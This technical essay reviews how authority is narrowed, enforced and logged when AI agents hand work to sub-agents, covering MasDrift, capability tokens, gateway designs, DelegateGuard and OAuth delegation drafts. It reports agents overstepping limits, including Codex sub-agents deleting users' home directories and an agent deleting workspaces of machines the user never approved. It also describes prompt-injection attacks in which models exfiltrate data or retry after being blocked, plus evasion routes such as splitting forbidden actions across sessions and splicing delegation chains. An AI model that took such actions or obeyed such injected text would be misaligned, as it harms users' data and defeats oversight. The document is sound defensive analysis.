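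The defences check calls against different policies. *Source* stores the original policy, P₀, outside the agents and checks every call against it, however many handoffs came before. *Chain* sends a policy down with the task. At each handoff, a model proposes a narrower version for the receiver, based on the inherited policy and the subtask, and ordinary code ensures that the result is never broader than the inherited policy. After k handoffs, Chain checks calls against the resulting policy, Pₖ, where Pₖ ⊑ … ⊑ P₀ and ⊑ means "no broader than".

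These are the ranges across the six model configurations, averaged over all the arrangements with several agents:

| | No defence | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.6% to 12.5% | 0.4% to 5.2% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Required calls blocked | None | 0.4% to 3.5% | 7.1% to 54.5% |
| Change in tasks completed, in points | None | −4.5 to +1.1 | −36.3 to −5.0 |
| Additional tokens | None | 6.6% to 19.3% | 16.2% to 42.0% |

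Chain almost eliminated unauthorized actions, but largely by preventing agents from completing their tasks. It blocked more than half of the required calls with Qwen and reduced the mixed Sol and Nano team's completion by 36.3 points.

Chain loses so much because the model that narrows the policy has to guess what agents further down will need. Suppose it reads that one branch will validate payments, so it sets the drafting tool to "never". If a worker in that branch later has to write the batch, no agent can restore the permission, because a policy can only get narrower. Each handoff is another chance to make this kind of mistake. Source's policy can also be wrong, but a model writes it only once, working from the employee's own words.

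The comparison puts Chain at a slight disadvantage because the model that narrows its policy never receives the original request. Fixed rules, or a person who knew the workflow, might narrow the policy more accurately. The result is therefore stronger evidence against letting a model guess the limits at each hop than against capability tokens or other ways of passing on limited authority.

Some unauthorized actions remained with Source, mainly because no user was present in the test and the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. Xu and colleagues then rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request. Unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less in every configuration. Completion fell by at most another 1.1 points, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8. However, rescoring a finished run can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

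A real employee would fall somewhere between these extremes. Source asked for confirmation on only 1.1% to 2.7% of calls, so she probably wouldn't be overwhelmed with requests. If she approved them without reading them, she would be acting just as the test software did.

MasDrift's requests are also easier for Source to handle than workplace requests might be, because each states a clear limit that stays the same throughout the run. If a user asked an agent to "get the vendor payments sorted by Friday", the policy model would have to infer whether that includes paying the vendors, and Source would apply that interpretation to every call.

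### The deleted home directory

All 600 tasks are synthetic, so evidence from real deployments would be valuable. Xu and colleagues open their paper with a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's Codex, but it is a weaker example of drift than they suggest.

Matt Shumer, a technology investor, wrote that "GPT-5.6-Sol just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* dates the deletion to 10 July, during a cleanup task in a highly autonomous mode of Codex. A sub-agent doing a review reportedly made a mistake with the value of `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of a user's home folder. It then ran a command to delete the whole folder and had removed much of the contents before Shumer stopped it. According to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Shumer acknowledged that he had used full-access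 mode, which lets Codex run directly on the computer.

Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions happened most often when the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes a further passage in which Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI didn't want this behaviour even in full-access mode and promised more safeguards.

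Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI traced the deletion to full filesystem access that the user's request had never authorized. Nobody asked Codex to delete a home folder, but Shumer had turned on full access himself. Neither he nor OpenAI describes a limit being lost between agents. By their accounts, the model got a path wrong, and its excessive access made the error more damaging. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't mention sub-agents.

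Another developer, Joey Kudish, described something closer to a failed handoff. He said that Sol finished his task, began a cleanup he hadn't requested, and gave a sub-agent an incorrect or incomplete path. The sub-agent began deleting files from his home directory, which he later recovered from backups. Even in this case, the handoff error was in a file path rather than a prohibition.

In a case from OpenAI's own testing, which Ticong also describes, an agent exceeded a user's permission without any reported handoff. The user had approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others and deleted their workspaces without asking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 warned that the model could treat an action as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. That makes a dropped prohibition especially dangerous, because the model may then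 treat the prohibited action as allowed.

### Faults on a production platform

Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, describes three faults that engineers found and fixed on a live enterprise AI platform, which the paper doesn't name. None of the faults was caused by an attacker.

- A gateway was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When it failed to tie the session to the workspace, it fell back to a broader, global form of access. Later requests reached resources outside the intended limits.
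- The service that let users into a workspace reported success even when that tie had failed. Users believed they were working inside the workspace's limits, and the record showed a delegation that had never taken effect.
- The platform checked the credentials of its extension components, which run agents, but not whether each component came from a verified build. An unverified one could have presented valid credentials.

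The first two faults show that ordinary error handling on a working platform can drop a limit. They don't support MasDrift's explanation, because no language model restated anything. The software dropped a technical restriction, and the user's instruction wasn't involved. The third fault is a gap in identity checking. Tallam also counts it as a case of broader authorization than intended, but describes only what an unverified component could have done.

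Three faults on one platform also can't show how common the problem is. Tallam doesn't say how many users or requests were affected, and concedes that the cases "do not constitute proof" of the paper's formal model.

The first two faults were fixed by refusing access whenever the session could not be tied to its workspace. The payment task needs a similar default. The payments system should refuse to issue the batch if it can't find a record that the employee approved it, even when the agent's instruction doesn't include a requirement to wait.

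## Authority that can only shrink, and what that cannot prevent

*Attenuation* narrows authority at each hop so that the receiver never holds more than the giver. A lost instruction or a malicious invoice can then trigger only actions the agent still has permission to take. This protects many kinds of action at once, whereas a payments system that refuses to issue a batch without an approval record protects only one.

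### A scope that shrinks at each hop

The rule is set intersection. Let S₀ be the set of actions the employee's account allows, and Rₖ the set that the role of the k-th agent in the chain allows. That agent's scope is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ∩ Rₖ

so it may take an action only if its own role allows the action and the previous agent in the chain could take it too.

In the chain where the drafting agent starts a sub-agent to assemble the batch, suppose administrators have been careless with two of the roles.

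| Who | What the role allows (R) | Resulting scope (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Not applicable | Read records, create a draft, issue a payment |
| Orchestrator | Read records, create a draft | Read records, create a draft |
| Drafting agent | Create a draft, change a vendor's bank details | Create a draft |
| Assembling agent | Create a draft, issue a payment | Create a draft |

The drafting agent's role still includes a permission to change bank details, left over from another task. The orchestrator doesn't have that permission, so the drafting agent doesn't get it either. The assembling agent's role includes permission to issue payments, but the orchestrator's role doesn't, and adding it to a later role can't restore it.

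Induction shows that Sₖ ⊆ S₀ for every k, however long the chain. This is true for k = 0, because a set contains itself. If it is true for some k, it is also true for k + 1, because Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Rₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ ⊆ S₀. An agent's reach therefore can't grow with its depth in the chain, however badly someone chose the roles and whatever the model has read.

Under the proof, reach can still stay the same, as it does when every role allows everything. The proof also covers only the actions an agent can take itself. A weak sub-agent may still get a stronger agent elsewhere in the system to act for it, as happened in the Now Assist tests.

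Once the orchestrator's scope excludes issuing payments, no agent below it can issue the batch, even after the employee approves it. Her approval has to start a new grant from S₀, limited to that batch. This is extra work, but it prevents any agent from paying before she approves.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that recent proposals agree that scope should narrow at each hop, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

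### Macaroons and Biscuit

An authorization server can apply the intersection whenever an agent exchanges a token, but this adds a request to every handoff. A *capability token* carries the authority itself, and its holder can narrow that authority without contacting the server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a simple design for such tokens.

A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The trick is to use each code as the key for the next one. If the payments system holds a secret key K, the signatures might run like this:

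```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation is read or draft")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation is draft")
```

The orchestrator holds a macaroon with the first caveat and the signature s1. To delegate, it adds the second caveat, computes s2, and gives the drafting agent the new macaroon without s1. The drafting agent can add a further caveat in the same way, using s2 as the key. It can't remove the second caveat, because that would require s1, which it can't compute from s2.

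When the drafting agent makes a call, the payments system recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with the signature. Then it checks every caveat against the request. All of them have to hold, so two caveats about the same thing permit only what both allow.

Birgisson and colleagues added third-party caveats for restrictions that depend on facts another service knows. In their example, a forum gives a user called Bob access to one stored item only if a separate authentication service confirms he has logged in. The same mechanism could express "not before I approve" if the orchestrator's macaroon allowed it to issue the batch only with proof from an approval service. The caveat contains a fresh key in two encrypted copies, one for the approval service and one for the payments system. Once the employee approves, the approval service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which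 may be valid for only a few seconds. The payments system then checks the signature with its own copy of the key.

Macaroons are fast to compute. On a server of the time, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a conventional RSA signature took 458. But verifying a macaroon requires the key K, and anyone with K can also forge one. Only the issuing service can therefore check it safely, which rules out a gateway run by another company. A macaroon is also a bearer token, although a caveat can tie it to a particular network address or connection.

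Biscuit, a later design, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so any service with the root public key can verify a token. A token is a chain of blocks, and each block's signature also covers the public key for the next block. The holder narrows the token by appending a block of checks written in a small logic language. A check for the drafting agent might be `check if operation("draft"), batch("417")`. Later blocks can add checks but can't increase the rights in the first block. In the documentation's example, adding one check to a token with four file permissions increases its size from 249 to 385 bytes. Tokens can expire, but revoking one early requires a record kept outside the token.

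### What a tool could verify offline

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 27 August 2026, would bring the same idea to ordinary OAuth tokens. It is an individual draft addressed to WIMSE, the IETF working group on identity for running software. Asor is affiliated with Attenu, and the reference software also has "Attenu" in its name. Asor rejects macaroons because of their shared secret, and Biscuit because it uses a format from outside the IETF with its own logic engine.

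Under this draft, the drafting agent would present the whole chain of tokens, starting with the first. The payments system would make eight checks and refuse the call at the first failure:

1. Every token has a valid signature, and the first token's signature matches a trusted root key.
2. Each later token contains the correct hash, or digital fingerprint, of its parent.
3. The tokens are in order, and the chain is no longer than the first token permits.
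4. Each token's authority fits inside its parent's.
5. No token has expired, and no child lasts longer than its parent.
6. The caller proves that it holds the private key belonging to the last token.
7. No token in the chain appears as revoked on a status list.
8. The last token permits the requested action.

None of this requires a call to an authorization server, although the payments system has to refresh its copy of the status list periodically. The second check stops an attacker from presenting a child token with a broader parent than its real one. Under the fourth check, a parent that limits payments to $10,000 can have a child with a limit of $5,000, but not one with no limit, because a missing limit counts as unbounded.

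The first check seems to have a gap. The draft specifies whose key must verify the first token, but not whose key must verify the others. Presumably each child token needs a signature from the agent that held its parent. If a service accepted any valid signature, someone who copied a parent token could issue themselves a child token, which would defeat the protection against theft.

Asor acknowledges other limitations. The orchestrator's broader token still works after the orchestrator delegates. A service with an old status list may accept a revoked token. The format restricts the length of a chain (five hops is suggested as a low setting) but not the number of sub-agents an agent may have. An orchestrator with a $10,000 limit could therefore give each of 20 sub-agents a $10,000 limit, and every token would pass even though the limits total $200,000.

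*AgentCap* (2026) proposes a similar check from the last token back to the first. Each verification checks every hop for revocation, without relying on an earlier result. The company must also write an explicit rule for each pair of agent types before one may delegate to the other.

### Why the model can't make the decision

A developer could instead put the limit in the agent's instructions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example "always ask before deleting" and points out that a model can ignore such an instruction or follow a later one that contradicts it. A rule at a policy enforcement point applies regardless of what the model produces.

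Models follow hostile instructions often enough for this to matter. Muruaga cites a public competition in which attackers got all 13 frontier models to comply, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. Small models can comply far more often. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) tested two open models on a delegated task with injected instructions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. In a later test, Qwen tried to send private email content to an outside address and, after a refusal, tried the same address again. The enforcement point blocked both attempts.

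Dantuluri and Sundi state the classical requirement that every access pass through a monitor that the agent cannot bypass. A gateway doesn't meet this requirement if the agent holds a credential that the payments system also accepts directly, or has a command line with open internet access. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore also recommend restricting outgoing network connections. Their monitor must also cover messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to start new agents, because data and authority can move through all of them.

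The gateway still needs a scope to enforce, and someone or something has to choose it.

### Who chooses the narrower scope

The delegating agent has the most information about the subtask. Letting it choose the sub-agent's permissions still can't increase authority, because it can't grant more than it has. But after reading a malicious invoice, it might grant a sub-agent all of its permissions. It can also grant too few, as in MasDrift, where models narrowed permissions so far that agents could not finish their work.

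An administrator can set a fixed role in advance, and text in an invoice can't change it. But the role has to cover every job the drafting agent might do, so it will usually be broader than any one job needs.

A policy compiled from the employee's request can fit the task more closely. *CAPMAS* (2026) combines such a policy with macaroon tokens, on the grounds that macaroons prevent an agent from gaining privileges but can't determine which ones a request needs. As with any policy translated from ordinary language, the translation can be wrong, and the tokens would still enforce it.

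A company can combine these by allowing an action only if it is in the parent's scope, the agent's role and the policy for the request. The induction still holds because another intersection can only remove actions. The role then limits the damage from a bad translation. I would give the delegating agent the least control, since it is the only one of the three that reads the invoices.

### Permitted actions that add up to a leak

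Suppose an agent needs to read a confidential contract and send email. Both permissions are legitimate, but together they let the agent email the contract to a stranger. Attenuation can't rule out this combination, because a scope lists actions individually and the agent needs both.

Giving one agent permission to read contracts and another permission to send email may not prevent a leak. The retrieval agent reads the contract and returns the text to the orchestrator, which passes it to the agent that sends email. The contract leaves the company even though each agent stays within its own scope.

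This is a failure of *composition*, in which individually permitted actions combine to break a rule. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) includes cases where two separate runs each comply but together break a rule. In its test, an agent running on an open model committed a composition failure involving consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action suited the task made no measurable difference, while one that checked the actions in combination eliminated the failures.

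*Aggregation inference* is the related problem with information. An agent may have permission to read several sources, but combining them may reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, a list of payments by vendor number and a list of contractor names by vendor number might each be harmless, but together they show what a named person earns.

Tallam expresses this as a function f that turns authorized sources d₁, …, dⱼ into a result r, and asks whether the requester may see r. The problem is old in statistics and in the handling of classified documents, but agents make it harder. A neural network computes f, so nobody has specified what it does. The agent may find new sources during the run, and the recipient may not know which ones it used.

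Tallam considers aggregation inference unsolved in general, and suggests recording which sources contributed to a result and restricting which sources agents may combine. The paper also cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios, though that figure covers several kinds of harm, not just aggregation inference.

### Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain

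Muruaga tries to prevent composition failures by keeping a record of the whole session outside the model. In this design, called the Agentic Principal Chain, the company's infrastructure signs an *authorization envelope* when a person starts a task. The envelope contains the scope, a budget and a declared purpose. A gateway narrows the envelope at each handoff and records the types of action agents have already taken.

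The scope covers resources, types of action, classes of data and forbidden combinations. At a handoff, the gateway takes the intersection of the first three but the union of the forbidden combinations, so restrictions accumulate and no agent can drop one.

The budget sets ceilings on the depth of delegation, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains, computing cost and total potential damage. Each resource has a potential damage score between 0 and 1. In Muruaga's illustration, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88, so if the agents have 0.70 left, none can touch the database. Muruaga proves by induction that reach, including what the budget still allows, can't grow along a chain if each agent inherits the amount already used. The proof covers a single chain, so agents working in parallel would also need to draw on one shared total.

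The gateway permits a call only if it passes six checks:

| Check | What it would mean in the payment task |
|---|---|
| Identity | The caller is a known agent in this chain |
| Scope | The action is within the agent's scope and budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination |
| Context | The call belongs to this task and the current policy |
| Approval | A high-impact action, such as issuing a payment, has a single-use approval for exactly that action |
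| Evidence | The log is available to record the action |
| Intent | The action fits the purpose declared at the start |

Suppose the company forbids changing a vendor's bank details and issuing a payment in the same session. Once any agent has changed the details, the gateway refuses every call to issue a payment, including calls from other agents. More generally, if a prohibited outcome needs two types of action and that pair is on the forbidden list, the gateway will refuse whichever comes second, so the outcome can't happen.

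This result holds only if the list includes a necessary pair for every prohibited outcome, the gateway decides calls one at a time, and the list does not change during the session. Some attacks avoid every forbidden pair. For example, an agent might read a secret, write it to a shared file and then send it through an internal channel. For these attacks, Muruaga adds forbidden sequences of three or more actions.

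A legitimate task may need two actions that are forbidden in combination, such as reading a contract and emailing it to a lawyer. The restriction can then be lifted before the session starts, based on the task's declared purpose. This lets the agent do the task, but the restriction no longer blocks a leak during it.

### What the 3,154 tests measured

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances. Of these, 1,054 come from InjecAgent and 400 from Agent Security Bench, both public tests of attacks on agents. Another 99 are delegation chains, and 43 are variants of attacks that Muruaga designed. The rest come from AgentDojo, a public collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and form two sets of 609 and 949 pairs of a task and an attack. These two sets overlap, so the total counts some pairs twice.

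For the 609 pairs, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. This is a sensible way to test the gateway because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists the attack. In the other two benchmarks, no model ran, and the software checked whether the gateway would block the attacker's tool.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | With it |
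|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the type of task | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |

The gateway works best against attacks that need a combination of actions. Most of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks got through because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the real task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, and succeeded because the list didn't forbid reading followed by deleting.

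The protection depends heavily on a complete list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The lists are short, with three to nine pairs for each area and up to eight longer sequences, so a security team could review one in an afternoon. But a procedure for writing the list can only measure how well it covers outcomes that someone has thought of. Muruaga also set up the rules separately for each benchmark area and corrected faulty policies before the final runs, so the 0% results reflect well-fitted lists and may not hold for a company's first attempt.

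The gateway also prevented some legitimate work. On the 949 pairs, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the software simulated a person approving them. The drop was larger in banking, the area closest to the vendor payments, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with simulated approvals. The checks added little delay, taking at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop-class processor.

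It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from forbidding combinations. In Muruaga's comparison with Progent, an earlier system that applies handwritten rules to tools, both systems reduced the measured attacks to 0% with similar task completion. Good rules for individual tools may therefore be enough for these benchmarks. The headline results also provide little evidence about delegation, since only the 99 chains tested multi-hop scenarios. All 99 gave the expected result, as they should if the code follows the proof.

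Muruaga is an independent researcher who wrote the paper alone, designed the adaptive attacks, and presents no data from a real deployment. Nobody has checked the proofs by machine. The code and data are public, so others can repeat most of the work. One of the adaptive attacks succeeded, as Muruaga expected, by dividing the forbidden actions between two sessions. In the payment task, one agent could change a vendor's bank details on Monday and another could pay that vendor on Tuesday, because each session starts with an empty history.

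### DelegateGuard and the destination outsiders can read

Even a complete list of forbidden combinations doesn't help when the task requires sending something to an outsider. Tran-Truong and colleagues examine this limit with DelegateGuard, a monitor that gives each agent a grant. The grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data the agent may carry, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the agent may delegate. A child grant can't include anything its parent lacks, and revoking a grant also revokes all its descendants.

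In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to another agent. This formatter is allowed to transform the text and send it back to the user. A clause hidden in the contract instructs the formatter to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The monitor blocks the transfer because that address isn't among the formatter's allowed destinations.

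Now suppose the employee lets the drafting agent send each vendor a note about its payment. The vendor's address has to be a permitted destination. If the agent puts another vendor's prices in the note, the monitor will allow it, and Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor of this kind must:

1. The monitor decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. It doesn't look at the content of a message or at how much the message contains.
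2. An outsider can read what arrives at some permitted destination, and the monitor allows a harmless message to go there.
3. A message containing a secret can have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain.
4. The monitor can't tell the two messages apart, so it allows both, and the outsider reads the secret.

The third step depends on the labels. If a trusted system labelled all data correctly, another vendor's prices would carry a label that this vendor's address isn't allowed to receive, and the monitor would block the note. The proof would then cover only secrets whose label the destination accepts. The paper is inconsistent about who controls the labels, since agents can't remove them in its design but declare their own in its adaptive attacks. Reliable labels would narrow the problem but not remove it, because one label often covers both a harmless summary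 and the details that should stay private.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction and three kinds of violation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 legitimate counterparts. The researchers rightly treat this as a check that the code follows its rules, because every attack involved an action outside the grant. They say the same of a run over 517,401 emails from the Enron archive, in which the monitor never examined the text.

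A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions granted.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Tracking of data labels | 3 | 0 |
| Monitor that searches outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks were in code review, where the agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. A plain list of permitted destinations leaked in the same three cases, so DelegateGuard did no better on this measure. But it blocked ten other attempts that the list allowed, in which an agent tried either to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

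Longer runs with Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. DelegateGuard cut the number of attacked workflows that leaked from 38 of 45 with no defence to nine, all in code review, and all 45 legitimate workflows finished. In three more workflows with destinations that outsiders could read, 36 of 84 attacks caused leaks. None did when every legitimate destination was treated as internal.

These results also depend on the first grant. DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component, the adapter, to turn the user's task into that grant, which the prototype does with templates. Adding one outside web address to the grant for convenience allowed 30 of the 45 original attacks to succeed, although the monitor worked exactly as before. Other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send, blocked all the legitimate work. A company would notice blocked work on the first day, but it might not notice an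 extra destination until someone used it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with a content check wherever outsiders can read what an agent sends. Such a check is hard to get right. Their own text monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate actions. The vendor's note is an easier case because ordinary software could write it from the invoice number, date and amount in the payment record, leaving the agent no free text to fill in. The agent might still convey something by choosing which invoices to include, but leaking a contract that way would be slow.

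## What the record shows about who acted

Controls on permissions and content will sometimes fail, and a payment will go out before the employee has approved it. The company then has to work out what happened from whatever its systems recorded. *Attribution* means connecting an action to the people and programs responsible for it. For the early payment, an investigator has four questions to answer:

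1. Which credential did the payments system accept?
2. Which running instance of which agent used that credential?
3. Who authorised the work?
4. Did the action match what that person asked for?

A log may identify the credential beyond doubt and contain nothing about the instance, the person or the request.

### Three entries for the same payment

Suppose the drafting agent issues batch 417 at 10:07, and the employee doesn't approve it until 10:31. Suppose also that an administrator once gave the agent's own account permission to issue payments, so the call succeeds whichever identity it arrives under. The payments log would contain one of these entries:

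```
Impersonation
10:07:12  issue_payment  batch=417  token=7f3a  allowed
          subject=finance-employee

Agent's own account
10:07:12  issue_payment  batch=417  token=b210  allowed
          subject=drafting-agent

Delegation
10:07:12  issue_payment  batch=417  token=c95e  allowed
          subject=finance-employee  actor=drafting-agent
          prior_actor=orchestrator
```

| Question | Impersonation | Agent's own account | Delegation |
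|---|---|---|---|
| Which credential? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which instance? | No, and no agent either | Only the registered agent | Only the registered agent |
| Who authorised the work? | Names the employee, but she may not have been involved | No | Names the employee, who authorised the agent |
| Did the action match the request? | No | No | No |

The impersonation entry is the most misleading, because it would look the same if the employee had pressed the "Issue" button herself. Six national cyber agencies warned of a similar problem in May 2026. In their example, an over-privileged agent acts under a trusted identity, and the system "produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, 2026). The entry for the agent's own account contains less information but is also less misleading, because an investigator can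 see that it doesn't identify a person.

The delegation entry is the best of the three, but it gives only the agent's directory name, "drafting-agent", and two instances of that agent may have been running at 10:07. If each instance gets its own token and the authorization server records which instance received it, the token's ID identifies the right instance. This also works when the agent uses its own account, but not when it shares the employee's session.

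None of the entries records what she asked for. If an approval service recorded her approval at 10:31, someone with both logs could see that the payment went out 24 minutes too early, but only if they could tell that the logs referred to the same batch.

### Why the logs don't join up

The payment task may leave traces in the orchestrator's message history, the authorization server, the MCP server, the approval service and the payments system. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, argues that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happened. They have no common way to connect the user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions in force and the resulting actions across different organisations' systems.

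The obvious remedy is to put a task identifier in every log. A web standard called Trace Context passes an identifier from one service to the next, and Kühlewind lists it among the existing tools. But if one component fails to forward the identifier, it will be missing from the logs of later services. Software, rather than the model, should attach it to each handoff, because a model restating a task might leave it out, just as models leave out a user's limits. Debugging tools often keep only a sample of requests, which is enough to find slow services but may not include the particular payment under investigation.

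Some hops may not use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), replying to the AUDIT proposal, asked for guidance on how delegation chains fit together when a hop relies on a cookie, a fixed key or a custom session token. If the MCP server logs in to the payments software with a fixed key, the payments log shows only that key as the caller, even if the agents recorded every earlier handoff.

Short-lived agents cause a different problem, because a log may outlast the material needed to explain what they did. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft, describes agents as numerous and started on demand, so they can't register in advance as OAuth expects. An anomaly agent that ran for twenty seconds may still have its ID in a log after the company has deleted everything the agent read. The investigator then knows which instance flagged or missed a payment, but can't tell whether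 it followed an injected instruction or made a mistake. To answer that, the company has to keep the instance's instructions, the documents it received and the results of its tool calls.

A complete delegation chain can also omit the agent that caused the problem. The drafting agent's authority came from the employee through the orchestrator, so its chain lists only the employee, the orchestrator and itself. If a malicious invoice causes the retrieval agent to report a wrong amount, the retrieval agent won't appear in that chain, because it supplied the amount but no authority. An investigator therefore needs a record of where the data came from as well as where the authority came from. The two sources often differ because sub-agents in parallel branches contribute to one result.

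### A valid chain for a delegation that never happened

Even a complete, properly signed delegation chain may be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a 26 February 2026 report to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, describes how an attacker could combine parts of two real delegations into one that never took place.

Suppose an attacker controls the orchestrator, which legitimately holds a token from the finance employee, and also obtains a credential belonging to a payroll agent that works only for the head of HR. The authorization server checks the token and the credential separately and finds both valid. RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. It may therefore issue a correctly signed token in which the payroll agent acts for the finance employee, for whom it has never worked, and the orchestrator appears as the earlier actor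 in the nested `act` claim.

The signature proves that the authorization server issued the token and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the two credentials the server received belonged together.

According to the report, the attack requires all of the following:

- The company uses nested `act` claims for chains of several hops.
- The attacker controls an agent that takes part in more than one chain.
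- That agent can present credentials from different delegations to the authorization server.
- The server doesn't check whether they belong together.
- Somebody relies on the chain's history for more than information, for example in an audit.

The report rates the weakness "Critical" for systems that use the chain in access decisions, audits or policy enforcement, but this is the author's own rating. The author line still contains the placeholder "Your name", and the report credits Claude and Gemini with helping to analyse and validate the finding from the text of the standard. It describes no test on a working authorization server. As a real-world parallel, it cites a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra, in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from. That case shows that a service can trust an actor token too readily, but it isn't an example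 of splicing.

"Critical" seems too strong as a general description, because an attacker with the payroll agent's credential can already do a lot of harm. The chain's accuracy also depends on how the attacker got the credential. If the payroll agent deliberately shared it, the two agents did cooperate, though without authorisation. If the attacker stole it, the record names an agent that took no part, and the investigator may question the wrong team.

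Earlier actors matter for attribution even though RFC 8693 treats them as "informational only", because investigators read the chain to learn its history. As the splicing report puts it, "If it can be logged, it will be used in audits." The "informational only" label also doesn't cover the payroll agent in the example, which appears as the current actor. RFC 8693 lets a service use the current actor in access decisions.

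If the employee's token has a `may_act` claim that names only the drafting agent, the authorization server can refuse the payroll agent. The check confirms the next agent's identity but not that its credential came from the same task, so it doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the drafting agent's credential. The report also suggests that the company keep its own record of delegations and check each chain against it, or that servers issue a signed receipt for every handoff.

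### Signing each handoff

In a June 2026 draft, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose something close to those receipts. The draft adds a `delegation_chain` claim to the access token that lists a record for each handoff, most recent first. The `act` claim still identifies who is acting now, and the new claim shows how the authority was passed to them.

| Part of the record | Status in the draft | Example |
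|---|---|---|
| Agent that delegates | Required | Orchestrator |
| Agent that receives | Required | Drafting agent |
| Time of the handoff | Required | 10:05:40 |
| Scope or detailed policy | Optional | Create drafts only |
| Summary for human readers | Optional | "Prepare batch 417 for review" |
| Reference to the person's original consent | Required in some cases | Consent record 2088 |
| Authorization server's signature | Required | |
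| Delegating agent's signature | Recommended | |

Both signatures cover the same fields, so they prove that the authorization server and the orchestrator signed the same description of the handoff. A compromised server can't invent a delegation by an honest orchestrator, because it doesn't have the orchestrator's private key. The orchestrator can't plausibly deny the delegation unless someone else had its key. If the orchestrator's signature is missing, which the draft permits, the server's signature is the only evidence of the handoff.

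The receiving agent doesn't sign any part of the record. In the payroll example, an attacker who controlled the orchestrator could presumably use its key to sign a handoff to the payroll agent. The signature would correctly identify the orchestrator as the source, which would help an investigator, but it wouldn't prove that the payroll agent took part. Proof of that would have to come from the server's own checks.

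Each signature also covers only its own record, and the signed fields don't include a fingerprint of the previous record. The reference to the person's consent could tie all the records to one task, but Liu and colleagues let some deployments leave it out. Without it, a service would have to trust that the authorization server had put the right records together.

Deleting an agent can also make its signatures impossible to verify. To check the orchestrator's signature, an investigator has to look up its public key from its identifier, and the draft treats the signature as unverifiable if the lookup fails. A company that creates and deletes thousands of agents would therefore have to keep their public keys for as long as it keeps the records.

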